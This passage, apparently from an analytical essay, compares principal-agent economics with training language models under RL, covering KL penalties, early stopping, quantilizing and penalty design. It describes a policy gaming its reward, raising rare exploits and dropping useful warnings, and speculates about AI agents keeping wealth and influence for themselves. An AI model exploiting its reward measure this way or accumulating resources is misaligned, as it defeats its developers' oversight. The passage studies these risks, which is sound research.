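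**Neglect.** The KL penalty has an important weakness that the normal example doesn't show. As the forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* notes, the penalty doesn't force the new policy to keep taking all the actions that the old one took. Suppose a reference model adds a useful warning to 10 percent of its answers. Dropping every warning adds only 0.11 nats to the KL divergence. Raising an exploit from one answer in a million to one in ten adds about 1.06 nats, ten times as much. Economists worry most about workers neglecting whatever the measure omits, and a KL penalty restrains that kind of change least.

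**Stopping.** *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) notes that training on human feedback typically brings its real gains early. The closest equivalent in pay to stopping training at that point is a capped bonus. In the normal example, a worwho earns nothing extra above a set score does just enough to reach it, and ends up at the same point as a policy whose training stops at that average score. Poblete and Spulber (2011) show that a capped bonus can be the best contract for a risk-neutral worker with limited liability. Their reason depends on how much extra effort a stronger incentive would produce in good and bad circumstances, not on a flaw in the measure.

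An employer could also end a scheme, or change its measure every year, before workers learn to exploit it. But a temporary bonus can't preserve a good result the way early stopping can, because a model keeps what it has learned when training stops, whereas the gain from the Kenyan prizes didn't outlast them.

**Quantilizing.** Suppose a district hires at random from the tenth of applicants whose classes had the highest scores. If one applicant in a thousand had cheated, then on average at most one hire in a hundred will have cheated. This is Taylor's guarantee at $q = 0.1$. But the guarantee covers only the behaviour that produced those scores. Once teachers know that high scores lead to a better job, more of them have a reason to cheat, and the pool gets worse. A quantilizer's reference policy doesn't change in response to the selection rule, unless developers train the next reference policy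 on the selected outputs.

**Control over the cost.** An employer can't choose how the cost of a teacher's effort rises, and can alter the trade-offs in a job only indirectly, through rules or by dividing up the tasks. A developer chooses both the penalty's formula and its strength. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, call the KL penalty a heuristic and recommend replacing it with their $\chi^2$ penalty.

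**Rents and promises.** Employers sometimes weaken incentives to save money, as the firm in Thiele's model does when a worker's pay can't be negative. Developers don't pay the model, so they don't have this reason for a strong penalty. Unlike a firm that pays subjective bonuses, they also don't have to win its trust before using their own judgment. The forum post *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* warns against drawing much from existing principal-agent models, because their results are sensitive to their assumptions and economists built them for other situations, but it suggests that new models could help estimate how much wealth and influence AI agents might keep for themselves. The last row of the table would no longer be empty for a system that can hold resources or bargain over its tasks.
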